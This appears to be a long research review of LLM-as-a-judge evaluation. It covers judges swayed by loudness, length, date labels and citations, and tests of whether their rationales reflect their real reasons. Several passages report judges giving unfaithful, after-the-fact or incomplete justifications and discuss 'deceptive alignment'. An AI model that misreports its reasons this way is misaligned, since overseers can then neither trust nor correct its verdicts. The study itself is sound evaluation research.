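In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested judges that listen to two clips and choose the one with better speech quality. They changed the volume of 80 synthetic utterances by 3 or 6 decibels. All five judges that compared clips preferred the version 6 decibels louder. Their preference rates ranged from 0.541 to 0.616, where 0.5 means no preference and a tie counts as half. At 3 decibels louder, only Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a clear preference.

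Human listeners also preferred the louder clips, at a rate of 0.612 on a sample of 12 pairs. Huo and colleagues still treat the judges' preference as a fault, because turning up the volume doesn't improve the speech. That is reasonable if developers use the judge to choose or train a speech system, since a system could score better just by being louder.

None of the rationales from one judge, UniSRM, contained "loud", "loudness" or "volume", and fewer than 1% contained other loudness terms such as "amplitude" or "level". All of them used general terms such as "naturalness" or "prosody" (the rhythm and intonation of speech).

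Loudness had a small effect, so most of those rationales didn't need to mention it. UniSRM preferred the clip that was 6 decibels louder 57.5% of the time. If the comparisons that loudness didn't decide split evenly, loudness decided about 15% of the total. A judge that fully reported its reasons should have mentioned loudness about that often at this volume difference, but UniSRM almost never did. The researchers didn't collect reasons from the listeners, so people might have left it out too.

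The rationales also rarely mentioned a larger effect. When two sentences meant the same, the judges preferred the more elaborate one 70.7% of the time, compared with 54.7% for listeners. For the three judges whose rationales were searched, at most 3% of the rationales mentioned length. One of these judges was Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose prompt listed the reasoning before the verdict, so asking for reasons first doesn't prevent the omission.

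Text judges behave similarly when the irrelevant detail is a label. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six older judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. They labelled one response as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first response 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date. On the creative texts, Claude 3 Haiku did so 71 points more often. Neither judge mentioned the dates in its rationales for those pairs.

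Two judges mentioned the dates on factual questions, Gemma 3 27B in 46% of its rationales and Qwen3 235B in 57%. Their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning the dates did not remove their influence. On the creative texts, the shifts were nearly as large, but Gemma never mentioned the dates and Qwen did so in only 5% of its rationales.

### Explanations for a choice between equals

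Tapwal and colleagues ran most of their label experiments on pairs of summaries that one model had written to say the same thing in different words. The judges saw these pairs with no labels, with labels attributing each summary to a kind of system, with those labels reversed, or with a credible-looking badge that carried no information.

The result without labels may be the most informative. The prompt allowed a tie, but judges that gave a verdict and then a short explanation almost never declared one. Judges that had to write and lock their notes before giving a verdict declared a tie on 82% to 94% of the pairs. The texts in each pair were equivalent, so the first group had very little real difference to report when explaining their preferences.

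The evidence on labels is less clear. Correct labels moved the ordinary judges' verdicts in the direction the labels favoured, but reversed labels hardly did. A judge that simply followed the labels should have followed the reversed ones too. Judges changed most of their verdicts when the researchers corrected the reversed labels, but a judge may change its answer just because it is told that earlier information was wrong.

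Some of the figures for explanations are also hard to believe. When the verdict stayed the same, the explanations reportedly changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the paper's formula, the embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) of the old and new explanations would have to point about 120 to 128 degrees apart, but embeddings of two comments on the same summaries should point in similar directions. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, a measure the paper also defines. Mistral 7B's explanations supposedly matched the labels most closely, with a score of 0.43, but 0.5 on that measure means no leaning either way.

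A test with padded summaries gives more believable numbers. When the researchers added redundant text to one summary, 4% to 11% of the ordinary judges' verdicts moved towards it. Between 30% and 55% of the explanations used language that fitted the padding, such as treating length as detail. With locked notes, at most 2% of verdicts moved. Telling judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made them more susceptible, with 9% to 14% of verdicts moving. But that prompt still put the verdict before the explanation, so the result doesn't show what happens when a judge writes about each criterion first.

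### Two readings of the evidence

Such results have two possible explanations. The judge may reach a verdict first and then write whatever would justify it (*after-the-fact justification*). Or the stated reasons may be real but incomplete. For example, a model judging speech clips might prefer one partly for its clear pronunciation and partly for its loudness, but mention only the pronunciation.

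The speech and date experiments show that rationales can be incomplete, but not that the reasons the judges gave had no influence. Huo and colleagues caution that a judge may have registered the loudness even if its rationale doesn't mention it. One of their results suggests that some stated reasons did influence the verdict. When they repeated the speech in one clip, only 10.5% of UniSRM's rationales mentioned the repetition, but the repeated clip lost 81% of the comparisons in which UniSRM mentioned it and 45% of the others.

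The order of the output doesn't show whether a rationale gives the real reasons for a verdict either. Marioriyad and colleagues asked for the choice before the reason, as did the ordinary prompt in Tapwal and colleagues' study, so the written reason can't have caused the verdict. It could still be accurate, just as a person can decide first and explain truthfully afterwards. In PRIMEAPE the rationale came first, and judges still wrote coherent defences of verdicts that people rejected. Those defences may accurately report mistaken reasons, or they may not reflect the judges' reasons at all. PRIMEAPE can't distinguish these explanations because it compares rationales with verdicts without testing what caused either.

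The equivalent summaries are better evidence that judges, at least small models, justify their verdicts after the fact. It also matters which influences judges mention. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave judges two answers with the same content, one of which had added source labels and citations. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 chose the cited version 85.8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash chose it about half the time. Whenever a judge chose the cited version, its rationale contained words about sources or citations, often to call the answer better supported or easier to verify.

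Judges may mention an influence mainly when it would pass as a legitimate reason. A citation, or a recent date on a factual question, sounds like a good reason to prefer an answer, while the date of a story or the volume of a clip does not. We would expect this pattern if judges write rationales to persuade. The evidence is only suggestive, because it compares different models on different tasks.

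A rationale can also mention something that did not affect the verdict. GPT-5.5 used words about sources in 96.5% of its rationales for ties on the same questions, where the citations had not decided the outcome. DeepSeek did so in 15.6%, so a mention of sources is much better evidence about DeepSeek's verdict than about GPT-5.5's.

Another approach is to check whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its own assessments. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had judges score responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall score. They fitted a formula of this kind to each judge's scores:

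> overall score = constant + weight₁ × correctness + … + weight₅ × style + error

A second version of the formula added squares and products of the criterion scores. The better of the two versions left 26% of the variation in overall scores unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. This suggests that the overall verdict depends on something the judge didn't report. But the prompt also told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the question at hand. A formula with fixed weights would also be a bad fit for a judge that sensibly gave safety more weight on medical questions than on poetry, so the unexplained share overstates the problem by an unknown amount.

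To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to manipulate the stated reason. Chuang, Wang and colleagues propose in *FaithLM* that if an explanation is faithful, contradicting it should shift the model's prediction. If a judge's rationale for failing the burn response is that the advice about a doctor was missing, convincing the judge that the advice was there should make a pass more likely. If the verdict doesn't change at all, the missing advice was probably not the reason.

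Training could explain why models write persuasive but unfaithful explanations. *Truthful or Fabricated?* reports that preference training can make explanations less faithful, because the reward model scores the response's quality and the explanation's acceptability together. By contrast, *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* traced how a model's internal states affect its answers and explanations, and found that models with alignment training tended to explain themselves more faithfully. Neither result comes from judges, so how such training affects a judge's rationales remains an open question.

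### What the rationale tells a reader about the verdict

The fact that a rationale supports its verdict is almost no evidence that the verdict is right. In the PRIMEAPE sample, a reader could infer the judge's verdict from 85% of the rationales when the judge was right and 87% when it was wrong. If a judge with those rates is right 80% of the time, a verdict whose rationale clearly supports it still has about an 80% chance of being right.

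Some faults in a rationale cast more doubt on the verdict than others. If a judge passes a response because of advice that isn't there, the pass has lost its justification and someone should grade the response again. A false complaint casts less doubt on a fail, since the response may deserve to fail for another reason. The burn response, for example, deserves to fail even when the judge wrongly says that it omits cooling. If the rationale only restates the question, the verdict may well be right, and the judge's accuracy on similar questions is the best guide to whether it is.

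A sound rationale is useful because a reader can check it against the response. If the judge fails the burn response for breaking off at "Cover it with" and omitting the advice about a doctor, the reader can quickly confirm both faults. The fail is then justified even if the judge decided first and found the faults afterwards. A pass needs more checking, because all four steps may be present but one of them harmful, and the reader has to know enough to recognize it. In a pairwise comparison, a true statement about one response's strengths is even weaker support for the verdict, since the other response may have strengths of its own.

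Whether the stated reason produced the verdict matters more for the next response than for the current one. A judge might fail a response and cite its lack of advice about seeing a doctor. If the judge failed it for some other reason and identified the omission only afterwards, it may pass the next response with the same omission.

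## Checks on the text of the rationale

A reader can check a rationale against the response, and software can do part of that work. Several checks examine only the rationale and leave the response unchanged. The least demanding check counts words, and the most demanding compares the judge's reasons with reasons that people have written. None of these checks can show whether a stated reason produced the verdict.

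### Word overlap

Everything of substance in a restatement comes from the question, so a program can look for restatements by checking where the rationale's words come from. It needs the question, the response and the rationale. It first drops words such as "the", "of" and "is" from all three texts, which leaves the *content words*. It counts each content word once and treats related forms as the same word, so "treating" matches "treatment" and "four" matches "fourth". It then calculates two shares:

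> question echo = content words found in the question but not the response ÷ all content words in the rationale

> grounding = content words found in the response but not the question ÷ all content words in the rationale

A word that appears in both texts, such as "burn", counts toward neither share, because the judge could have taken it from either text. These measures are only an illustration, and no one seems to have published or tested them in this form.

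If the burn question reads "Four steps for treating a minor burn, and advice on when to see a doctor", seven content words appear only in the question and eight appear only in the response (hold, cool, running, water, take, rings, tight, cover). The four constructed rationales for the burn response then score as follows.

| Rationale | Content words | From the question only | From the response only | Question echo | Grounding |
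|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | 17 | 7 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Re-solving | 19 | 2 | 6 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Calls the response complete | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Sound | 17 | 4 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

The restatement has the highest echo and no grounding, as it should. But the re-solving rationale scores better than the sound one on both measures, because any good answer to the burn question will share words with the response.

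Correct complaints about omissions cause a worse problem. The sound rationale ends, "The fourth step and the advice about a doctor are missing." Four of the five content words in that sentence come from the question, so on its own it has no grounding and an echo of 0.80, nearly twice that of the restatement. A judge that reports an omission has to name something the response lacks, which usually comes from the question. The false claim "The response gives four clear steps and explains when to see a doctor" has an echo of 0.50, so a program that flags high echo would flag the true complaint first.

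Applying the measures only to favourable verdicts avoids most of this problem, because a judge should be able to name something in a response it passes. The rationale for a fail may reasonably mention only what the response lacks.

Echo also fails when the response repeats the question. If the burn response had opened with "Here are four steps for treating a minor burn, and advice on when to see a doctor", every content word of the question would appear in both texts, and the restatement's echo would fall to zero. Grounding is the more useful measure because it would still be zero for the restatement.

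A fixed cut-off for grounding is unlikely to work across datasets. Zhao and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 used words about sources and citations in 31% of its rationales for ties on one set of artificially altered answers, and in 97% on a set where the citations occurred naturally. It is safer to rank the passes within one dataset by grounding and read the lowest first.

### Required quotations

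An evaluator can also have the judge quote the passage it relies on, then use a program to search the response for the quotation. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) first numbers the sentences of the text. The judge gives a sentence number with each quotation, and the quotation must appear word for word in that sentence.

This requirement would reject two of the burn rationales. The restatement has nothing to quote, and the re-solving rationale relies on "a clean non-stick dressing", which the response never mentions. The rationale that calls the response complete could still pass by quoting "Hold the burn under cool running water" as a clear step.

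An exact-match check rejects many genuine quotations. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help professionals breach their codes of ethics. Its judge gave a quotation from the answer for each of 1,343 breaches of a prohibition, but only 62.3% of the quotations appeared there word for word. In another 288 cases the judge had only left out Markdown symbols, and in 133 it had shortened or reordered the text. The remaining 85 quotations (6.3%) did not occur in the answer at all. Removing the formatting before the comparison would have raised the match rate to 83.8%.

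A judge can quote a response accurately and still misread it. If a response warns "Never spread butter on the burn", a judge could quote "spread butter on the burn" and fail the response for bad advice, and the program would still find an exact match. A judge can also overstate what a relevant passage shows, for instance by citing "See a doctor if necessary" as proof that the response explains when to see one.

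A person or a model therefore has to decide whether the quotation supports the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which examines how well models support clinical claims with quotations from guidelines, includes a prompt for a model acting as this auditor. The auditor may use only the quotation as evidence, and when it can't decide between two verdicts it must choose the less favourable one. It may read the question for context but must never count it as evidence. A check on judges needs this last rule, since without it an auditor might accept a claim about the response because the question asked for the same thing.

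To check whether a judge has misread an incomplete response as complete, the prompt can tell it to copy the last few words of the response before grading. A program then compares those words with the end of the answering model's original output. If they differ, either the judge misreported the ending or a script removed it before the judge received the response. The check works only if the evaluator has stored the full response. It also can't show that the judge understood what it copied, because a judge can copy an unfinished ending such as "Cover it with" and still pass the response. This check, too, appears to be untested.

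A short quotation isn't enough evidence for some criteria. Hong and colleagues turned each scoring guide into a checklist of 20 items. For argumentative essays, an average of 6 items needed only a quotation from one sentence, 7 needed a whole paragraph, and 7 needed a statement about the entire essay with sample passages. When no passage can settle an item, as with a subjective preference, their system lowers its confidence or flags the item for human review.

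Their scoring prompt also requires an exact number of quotations for each quality the judge scores. It tells the judge to lower its confidence instead of inventing evidence, but the judge must still supply the full number of quotations. A prompt for checking rationales should let the judge answer "none".

There is little evidence that quotations make verdicts more accurate. When Hong and colleagues removed them from a pipeline that used GPT-4o-mini, agreement with human scores fell on all four datasets, but only by 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the standard errors were about as large. Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source material and made the judge cite one for each complaint, and the average number of false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88. Those citations pointed to the source, not the response, so the result only suggests what quoting the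 response would do. The better reason to require quotations is that they make a rationale much quicker to check.

### A list of requirements

Quotations alone don't reveal omissions, so the evaluator also needs a list, as in Fox and colleagues' experiments with medical notes. One model call reads the question, without seeing the response, and lists what an answer needs. The judge then marks each item as present, absent or cut off, and quotes a passage for each item that is present or cut off. A program checks the passages as before. For the burn response, the result should look like this.

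| Requirement | Mark | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Present | "Hold the burn under cool running water" |
| Second step | Present | "Take off rings or anything else tight near it" |
| Third step | Cut off | "Cover it with" |
| Fourth step | Absent | None |
| When to see a doctor | Absent | None |

A correct complaint about an omission no longer resembles a restatement, because the judge reports it by marking an item.

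The list can change each time a model writes it. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o convert the same scoring guides into lists three times. For summaries, the number of items that called for a single-sentence quotation averaged 11.7 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 7.2 across the three runs. They therefore fix one list and reuse it for every text in the task. An evaluator who draws requirements from individual questions should likewise fix one list per question, because otherwise two models that answer the same question may be judged against different requirements.

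Judges may ignore a special label for truncated text. Anichkov and colleagues' prompt told the judge to mark a truncated answer "unclear" instead of reporting that something was absent from it. The judge still reported an absence in 123 of its 126 verdicts on truncated answers. A program that checks the stop reason can apply this kind of rule more reliably than the judge.

The evaluator also needs a rule for turning the marks into a verdict. Hong and colleagues give each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present and 2 for clearly present, then divide the total by the maximum to get a raw score. The burn response scores 5 out of 10 by that formula, and a response that lacks only the advice about a doctor scores 8. The total, like Fox and colleagues' averages, can hide an essential omission, so the rule should fail any response that lacks an essential item.

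It is better to have a program apply the rule than to ask the judge for an overall verdict, because a judge can list the evidence correctly and still give a verdict that doesn't follow from it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied judges that ruled for one side of a claim when the evidence was mixed, although their instructions allowed a verdict that took neither side. In one condition, the judges first listed the evidence for and against the claim and could see that list when they gave a verdict. In most of the cases where they still ruled for one side, they had listed the opposing evidence. Two open-weight judges did this less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. In *TenetBench*, the judge records three separate observations about each answer, and a fixed function turns them into the final category.

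The rule needs to state how much each item matters, because two graders can find the same omission and weigh it very differently. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), an examiner and Claude Opus 4.6 both noted that a Thai bar exam candidate had failed to cite the decisive section of the law, but the examiner gave the answer 1.0 and Claude gave it 5.5. Two other examiners gave the same answer 7.0 and 8.0, and one of them thought the section was implicit in the candidate's reasoning, so Claude was not obviously the one in error.

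A requirement list still needs a separate check for false statements. The response that recommends butter would get five marks of "present", since spreading butter on a burn counts as a step. The list can also leave out requirements that the user never stated. Using a list also takes more output, and Hong and colleagues' full method used two to four times as many tokens per text as asking for a score directly.

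### A second model that grades the rationale

A program can't tell whether a judge has found the right fault, and requiring the right fault can greatly change how skilled a judge appears. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges had to notice when an answer relied on a clause that a newer version of a document had replaced. When any complaint about a faulty answer counted as a catch, Qwen2.5 14B caught 62% of the faults and Gemma caught 76%. When the judge had to give the right reason, that the clause was no longer in force, the rates for the same replies were only 33% and 24%. Both judges also complained about many of the correct answers.

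It proved difficult to decide automatically which reasons are right. The study's scoring program agreed with a human annotator on only 35 of 50 replies (70%), while the researchers had required 95% agreement in advance. Ten of the 15 disagreements concerned whether the judge had named the wrong clause or given the wrong reason.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check the judge's rationale. The check is easier because the evaluator receives the correct answer and the type of error the researchers planted, along with the question, the flawed answer, and the rationale. It accepts the rationale only if the judge identified that specific error. It rejects generic praise and complaints about other faults, even real ones.

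To validate the evaluator, one annotator reviewed 120 of its decisions and agreed with 110 (91.7%, Cohen's kappa 0.826). The annotator accepted all 42 rationales that the evaluator had accepted and 10 of the 78 that it had rejected. Six of those ten concerned omissions, where it is harder to tell whether a rationale has identified the missing detail.

The paper reports a false-negative rate of 12.8% (10 of 78), but this is the share of the evaluator's rejections that were wrong. A false-negative rate is usually the share of acceptable rationales that an evaluator rejects, which in this sample is 10 of 52, or 19.2%. The sample also included every rejection from a larger set of 700 rationales but only a few of the acceptances. If all the other acceptances were right, the evaluator wrongly rejected 10 of 632 acceptable rationales, or 1.6%. The evaluator is therefore strict, but less so than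 a 12.8% false-negative rate would imply.

The annotator found no false positives but checked only 42 acceptances, so the true error rate among acceptances could still be about 7%. The annotator could also see the evaluator's decisions, which probably raised the agreement between them.

A more serious limit is that ordinary evaluations have no planted error. The researchers wrote a second prompt for these cases, which accepts any specific and substantive reason, but the human review did not cover it. The 91.7% shows that a model can recognise a known error in a rationale, but it is little evidence of how well the model would do if it also had to find the error.

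How well a judge detects unfaithful explanations depends partly on how the question is worded. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three judges rate explanations of why someone's request had been denied. When asked whether an explanation was correct, the judges rated nearly all of them correct, and their ratings barely separated faithful explanations from unfaithful ones (AUC 0.54 to 0.56). When asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUC of 0.97 and Gemma 4 31B reached 0.92. Qwen3.8 27B, a weaker judge, reached only 0.67 even with this better question.

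For an unfavourable rationale, the evaluator might similarly ask, "If the model corrected every fault named here, would the response meet all the requirements?" For the sound burn rationale, the answer is yes. If a judge had complained only about the missing fourth step, the answer would be no, showing that the rationale was incomplete. Asking "Is this rationale correct?" would not reveal the omission, because the complaint about the fourth step is true.

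### Shared blind spots

A second model used to check the rationale may make the same mistakes as the first. If neither model has learned that butter can make a burn worse, the second will approve a rationale that lists butter among four good steps. Both may also have learned to accept the same kind of fluent explanation.

Choosing a model from another developer may help less than one would hope. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, GPT-4o graded the same 120 rationales as Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same prompt. GPT-4o disagreed with the annotator on 17 of them and Sonnet on 10, while the two models disagreed with each other on 13. As every decision was a plain yes or no, the number of mistakes they shared follows from these figures:

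> shared mistakes = (17 + 10 − 13) ÷ 2 = 7

GPT-4o therefore repeated seven of Sonnet's ten mistakes. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have shared one or two. Some of the seven may be borderline rationales or annotator errors, so the overlap is not an exact measure of shared blind spots. But both models were given the correct answer, and models that rely on their own knowledge will probably share more mistakes.

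Sonnet showed no sign of favouring its own family. Of 26 rationales by Claude judges, it accepted 13, while GPT-4o accepted 18 and the annotator 19.

The objection is strongest when finding the fault requires knowledge both models may lack. It matters much less for restatements, since a model doesn't need to know anything about burns to see that a rationale never describes the response. When such knowledge is needed, the second model should have something the first did not, such as a reference answer or the source material. Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest that a correct reference helps most on questions a judge can't answer by itself.

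It may also help to have the second model assess the response before it reads the rationale. Anichkov and colleagues hid the judge's verdicts from their human annotators because people who see a model's verdict tend to accept it. Models may or may not do the same when they grade rationales, but the precaution takes little extra work.

### Comparison with human reasons

The most expensive check compares the judge's reasons with reasons that people gave for the same responses. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls its measure *Rationale Consistency* and the procedure that computes it *MetaJudge*.

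The HelpSteer3-Atomic benchmark draws on HelpSteer3, a collection of response pairs for which people recorded a preference and explained it. GPT-5 split the explanations for each pair into separate reasons, keeping specific criticisms and discarding vague or contradictory remarks. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs, divided equally among code, general conversation, science and technical subjects, and multilingual tasks. Each pair has three to seven human reasons, 4.4 on average.

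The judge under test lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Another model compares the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1. A full match scores 1, a reason that touches on only part of the human point scores 0.25, and a vague reason that doesn't locate the problem scores 0. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human reason. The score for a pair is:

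> total score of the best one-to-one matching ÷ number of human reasons

Rationale Consistency is the average of these scores over all the pairs.

The same calculation works for a single response. Suppose a person gave three reasons for failing the burn response: the third step breaks off, the fourth is missing, and so is the advice about a doctor. A judge that identifies the broken step and the missing advice, and adds only that the response "could be more thorough", scores 2 out of 3, or 0.67. A judge that puts all three faults in one sentence scores at most 0.33, because each sentence can match only one human reason. This rule stops a judge from getting full marks with one sweeping complaint, but it also penalises a judge that writes compactly.

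Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best scored only about 0.4 on Rationale Consistency. The measure separated some models that accuracy did not. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, the user wanted advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both models chose the right response. o3 noted that the other response exceeded the limit and never named the game. o3-mini praised the winner for its emoji and for its heading, which said that the advertisements were under 100 characters. It gave the response credit for repeating the user's requirement without checking whether the text met it.

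Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that hides its real aims during training. Their results show that a judge can often pick the right response without mentioning what people objected to, but not that the judge intends to deceive.

A score of 0.4 is also not as bad as it looks. A judge limited to five reasons can score at most 5/7, or 0.71, on a pair for which people gave seven. A sound reason gets no credit if no person mentioned it. The judge in DeLucia and colleagues' study that raised different but sensible concerns about lifting weights in pregnancy would have received no credit for them. Interpreting the score properly requires knowing how well one person's reasons match another's. However, the measure ignores false reasons, so a judge that finds two of three human reasons still scores 0.67 if it also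 invents three faults.

MetaJudge uses a model to match the reasons, so the objection about shared blind spots applies here too, but less strongly. The matching model doesn't have to determine whether butter is harmful if a person has already written that it is. When Wang and colleagues replaced the matching model, Qwen3 Plus, with DeepSeek-R1, the judges' scores hardly changed (R² = 0.983). The averages are therefore stable, but both models could still make the same match where a person would reject it.

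The main obstacle is that people must write the reasons, so the method is better suited to comparing judges on a fixed benchmark than to checking every rationale in a new evaluation. Wang and colleagues also define seven labels for common faults, which another model can apply to rationales without human reasons. These faults include judging only style, praising one response without comparing it with the other, making unverifiable claims, and contradicting another part of the same rationale.

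When judges were trained only to reach the right verdict, the share of reasons labelled as praising one response without a comparison rose from 18% to 62%, and Rationale Consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21. When the training also rewarded matching human reasons, one-sided praise almost disappeared and Rationale Consistency rose to 0.37. That rise is unsurprising, since the training rewarded a closely related measure, but accuracy on JudgeBench, a separate test, also improved, from 70.0% to 79.1% for one model and from 75.7% to 82.0% for another. Rewarding only the reasons did not work, because the model then gave verdicts that contradicted them.

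## Tests that alter the response and watch the judge

A perturbation test shows whether the judge would have written much the same rationale about a different response, which the checks on a rationale's text do not show. The evaluator changes a response in a known way, has the judge grade it again, and compares the two verdicts and the two rationales.

### Why no one has to grade each response

Suppose the model had answered the burn question in full:

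> 1. Hold the burn under cool running water.
> 2. Take off rings or anything else tight near it.
> 3. Cover it with a clean non-stick dressing.
> 4. Take a painkiller if it hurts.
>
> See a doctor if the burn is large, deep or on the face.

If a program deletes the last sentence, the response gets worse because it loses advice the user asked for. The evaluator knows this without deciding what grade either version deserves. A judge that passes the full version should fail the shorter one, or at least score it lower. If neither the verdict nor the score changes, the judge has made a mistake.

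Software testers call this *metamorphic testing*. In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) applied 36 rules of this kind to three language models. They stress the method's main advantage, that it finds faults without human-labelled data.

Human labels can also mislead. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that simple predictors using only the surface form of two answers could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge could therefore agree with many of those votes by relying on surface form too. In a perturbation test, by contrast, the evaluator chooses what differs between the two versions.

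Whether a score should rise, fall or stay the same depends on the criterion. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) gives the example of adding relevant detail, which should lower a score for concision but can raise one for coverage. Deleting the advice about a doctor should lower a score for completeness but not change one for tone.

A judge can choose the same answer after the two answers swap places and still be wrong. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, GPT-4o-mini chose the same answer in both orders 80.9% of the time, but chose the right answer in both orders only 61.0% of the time.

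### What to count

Three rates describe the result when the judge gives a pass or a fail and the test starts from responses it passed:

> detection rate = harmful edits that turn the verdict to a fail ÷ all harmful edits

> false-alarm rate = harmless edits that turn the verdict to a fail ÷ all harmless edits

> mention rate = harmful edits that the rationale correctly names ÷ all harmful edits

With numerical scores, a lower score takes the place of a fail.

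The detection rate and the false-alarm rate should be read together, because a useless judge can score perfectly on either one. A judge that passes everything without reading it never raises a false alarm and so looks perfectly stable, while one that fails every altered response detects every fault. Chen and colleagues point out that a simple average gives both judges the same mark. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate is more sensible because it gives both judges zero, but the evaluator should still report the two rates separately.

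A stricter judge usually catches more faults but also raises more false alarms, which makes judges hard to compare. Chen and colleagues therefore asked seven judges for scores and set the pass marks themselves, to compare the judges at similar levels of stability. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. On average, they kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of edits that made the claim too strong or too broad. Deleting the conditions under which researchers had observed an effect, the edit most like an omission, changed the verdict 37.9% of the time.

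The mention rate shows whether the judge failed a response for the right reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* combines all three ideas in one number by taking the rate at which the judge catches errors for the right reason and subtracting the rate at which it raises false alarms on matched correct answers.

### Cutting the response at fixed points

The evaluator starts with complete responses that the judge passes. A program keeps, say, the first 90%, 60% and 30% of the words of each, and the evaluator records which requirements each shortened version still meets. The judge then grades every version in a separate call, so that it can't compare them. Its verdict should never improve as the response gets shorter, and it should change to a fail once a cut removes something essential.

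This test compares each truncated response with its own complete version, so differences in the questions can't explain the result, as they could in a comparison between naturally truncated responses and other responses.

A judge that passes the shortest versions is treating truncated responses as complete. A fail is harder to interpret, because the cause may be the missing advice about a doctor or only that the text stops mid-sentence.

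### Deleting one requirement and keeping the ending

To tell those explanations apart, the evaluator removes one required element but leaves a response that still looks finished. For the burn response, the evaluator could delete the sentence about a doctor, which leaves four complete steps, or delete the third step and renumber the fourth. A judge that fails the cut-off versions but passes these detects broken endings but does not detect missing content.

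As a control, the evaluator can make the reverse edit, keeping the whole response and adding an unfinished closing line such as "If you would like, I can also". If the judge now fails the response for being incomplete, it is reacting to the ending alone.

The deletion has to remove every mention of the element. In Fox and colleagues' experiments with medical notes, the best basic judge had a ranking score of 0.690 (guessing gives 0.5) when the edit removed a fact completely. The score fell to 0.526 when the note had stated the fact twice and the edit removed it only in part. The lower score is weak evidence against the judge, since some of the fact was still in the note.

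### Replacing the response

The third test keeps the question and replaces the response, first with a blank and then with an answer to another question. The judge should fail both replacements. If it passes a blank response to the burn question because "the response gives four clear steps", its rationale must have come from the question.

Some evaluation software rejects empty text or skips the item, so a neutral placeholder such as "[no response]" may be necessary. A blank response is an easy test, because the judge only has to notice that nothing is there. An answer about treating a minor cut is a harder test, because it might also have four steps and advice on when to see a doctor. A judge that checks only the general structure of an answer could pass it.

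Restatement and re-solving produce different results in this test. A judge that only restates the question may give the same verdict and nearly the same rationale whatever the response contains. A judge that re-solves the problem will often correctly fail the replacement, because it doesn't match the judge's own answer. The re-solving then shows only in the rationale, which contains the same worked solution for the original, the blank and the swapped answer.

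No one seems to have published a version of this test that compares the rationales. The closest result is from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, which found that judges sometimes pass near-empty responses to mathematics questions.

### Rephrasing without changing the content

The last test measures false alarms. The evaluator rewords the response, keeps every instruction and condition, and expects the same verdict. For example, "Hold the burn under cool running water" might become "Run cool water over the burn." If the verdict changes, that suggests the judge depends on wording, and the new rationale may show which words mattered.

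Judges can also grade the same response differently on a second reading. If an evaluator selects responses because the judge passed them once, some will fail the second time by chance. It is worth having the judge regrade the unchanged responses to measure how often this happens. Only false alarms above that rate are evidence that the rewording had an effect.

### A constructed example

Suppose an evaluator has 100 complete responses to first-aid questions. Each question asks for several steps and for advice on when to see a doctor. The judge passes all 100 responses. The evaluator then runs three of the tests. The results below are invented.

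| Version of the response | Responses | Judge now fails it | Rationale reports a broken ending | Rationale reports missing content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 90% of words, nothing required lost | 60 | 9 | 12 | 1 |
| First 90% of words, something required lost | 40 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| First 60% of words | 100 | 52 | 55 | 14 |
| First 30% of words | 100 | 91 | 88 | 37 |
| Advice about a doctor deleted, ending finished | 100 | 11 | 0 | 8 |
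| Rephrased | 100 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

Every response in the 60% and 30% rows has lost something required. Adding the 40 from the first cut gives 240 harmful cuts. The judge failed 153 of these, a detection rate of 64%, which seems respectable given that it failed only 5% of the rephrased responses.

The judge did worse in the rest of the table. After the first cut, it failed 25% of the responses that had lost required content and 15% of those that had not. With so few responses, the 10-point gap could be due to chance. In its rationales for the 240 harmful cuts, the judge reported a broken ending 152 times but missing content only 54 times.

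The deletion test supports the obvious explanation. When the advice about a doctor was removed but the ending was left intact, the judge failed only 11 of 100 responses, not much more than the 5 it failed after rephrasing. This judge detects broken text but mostly doesn't detect missing content. An evaluator could find much of that broken text more easily by checking the stop reason, but would still need another way to find responses that end neatly without the advice.

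The judge might also have been marking down short responses. Giving it brief but complete versions of the same answers would test that.

### Blind spots in the judges of 2024

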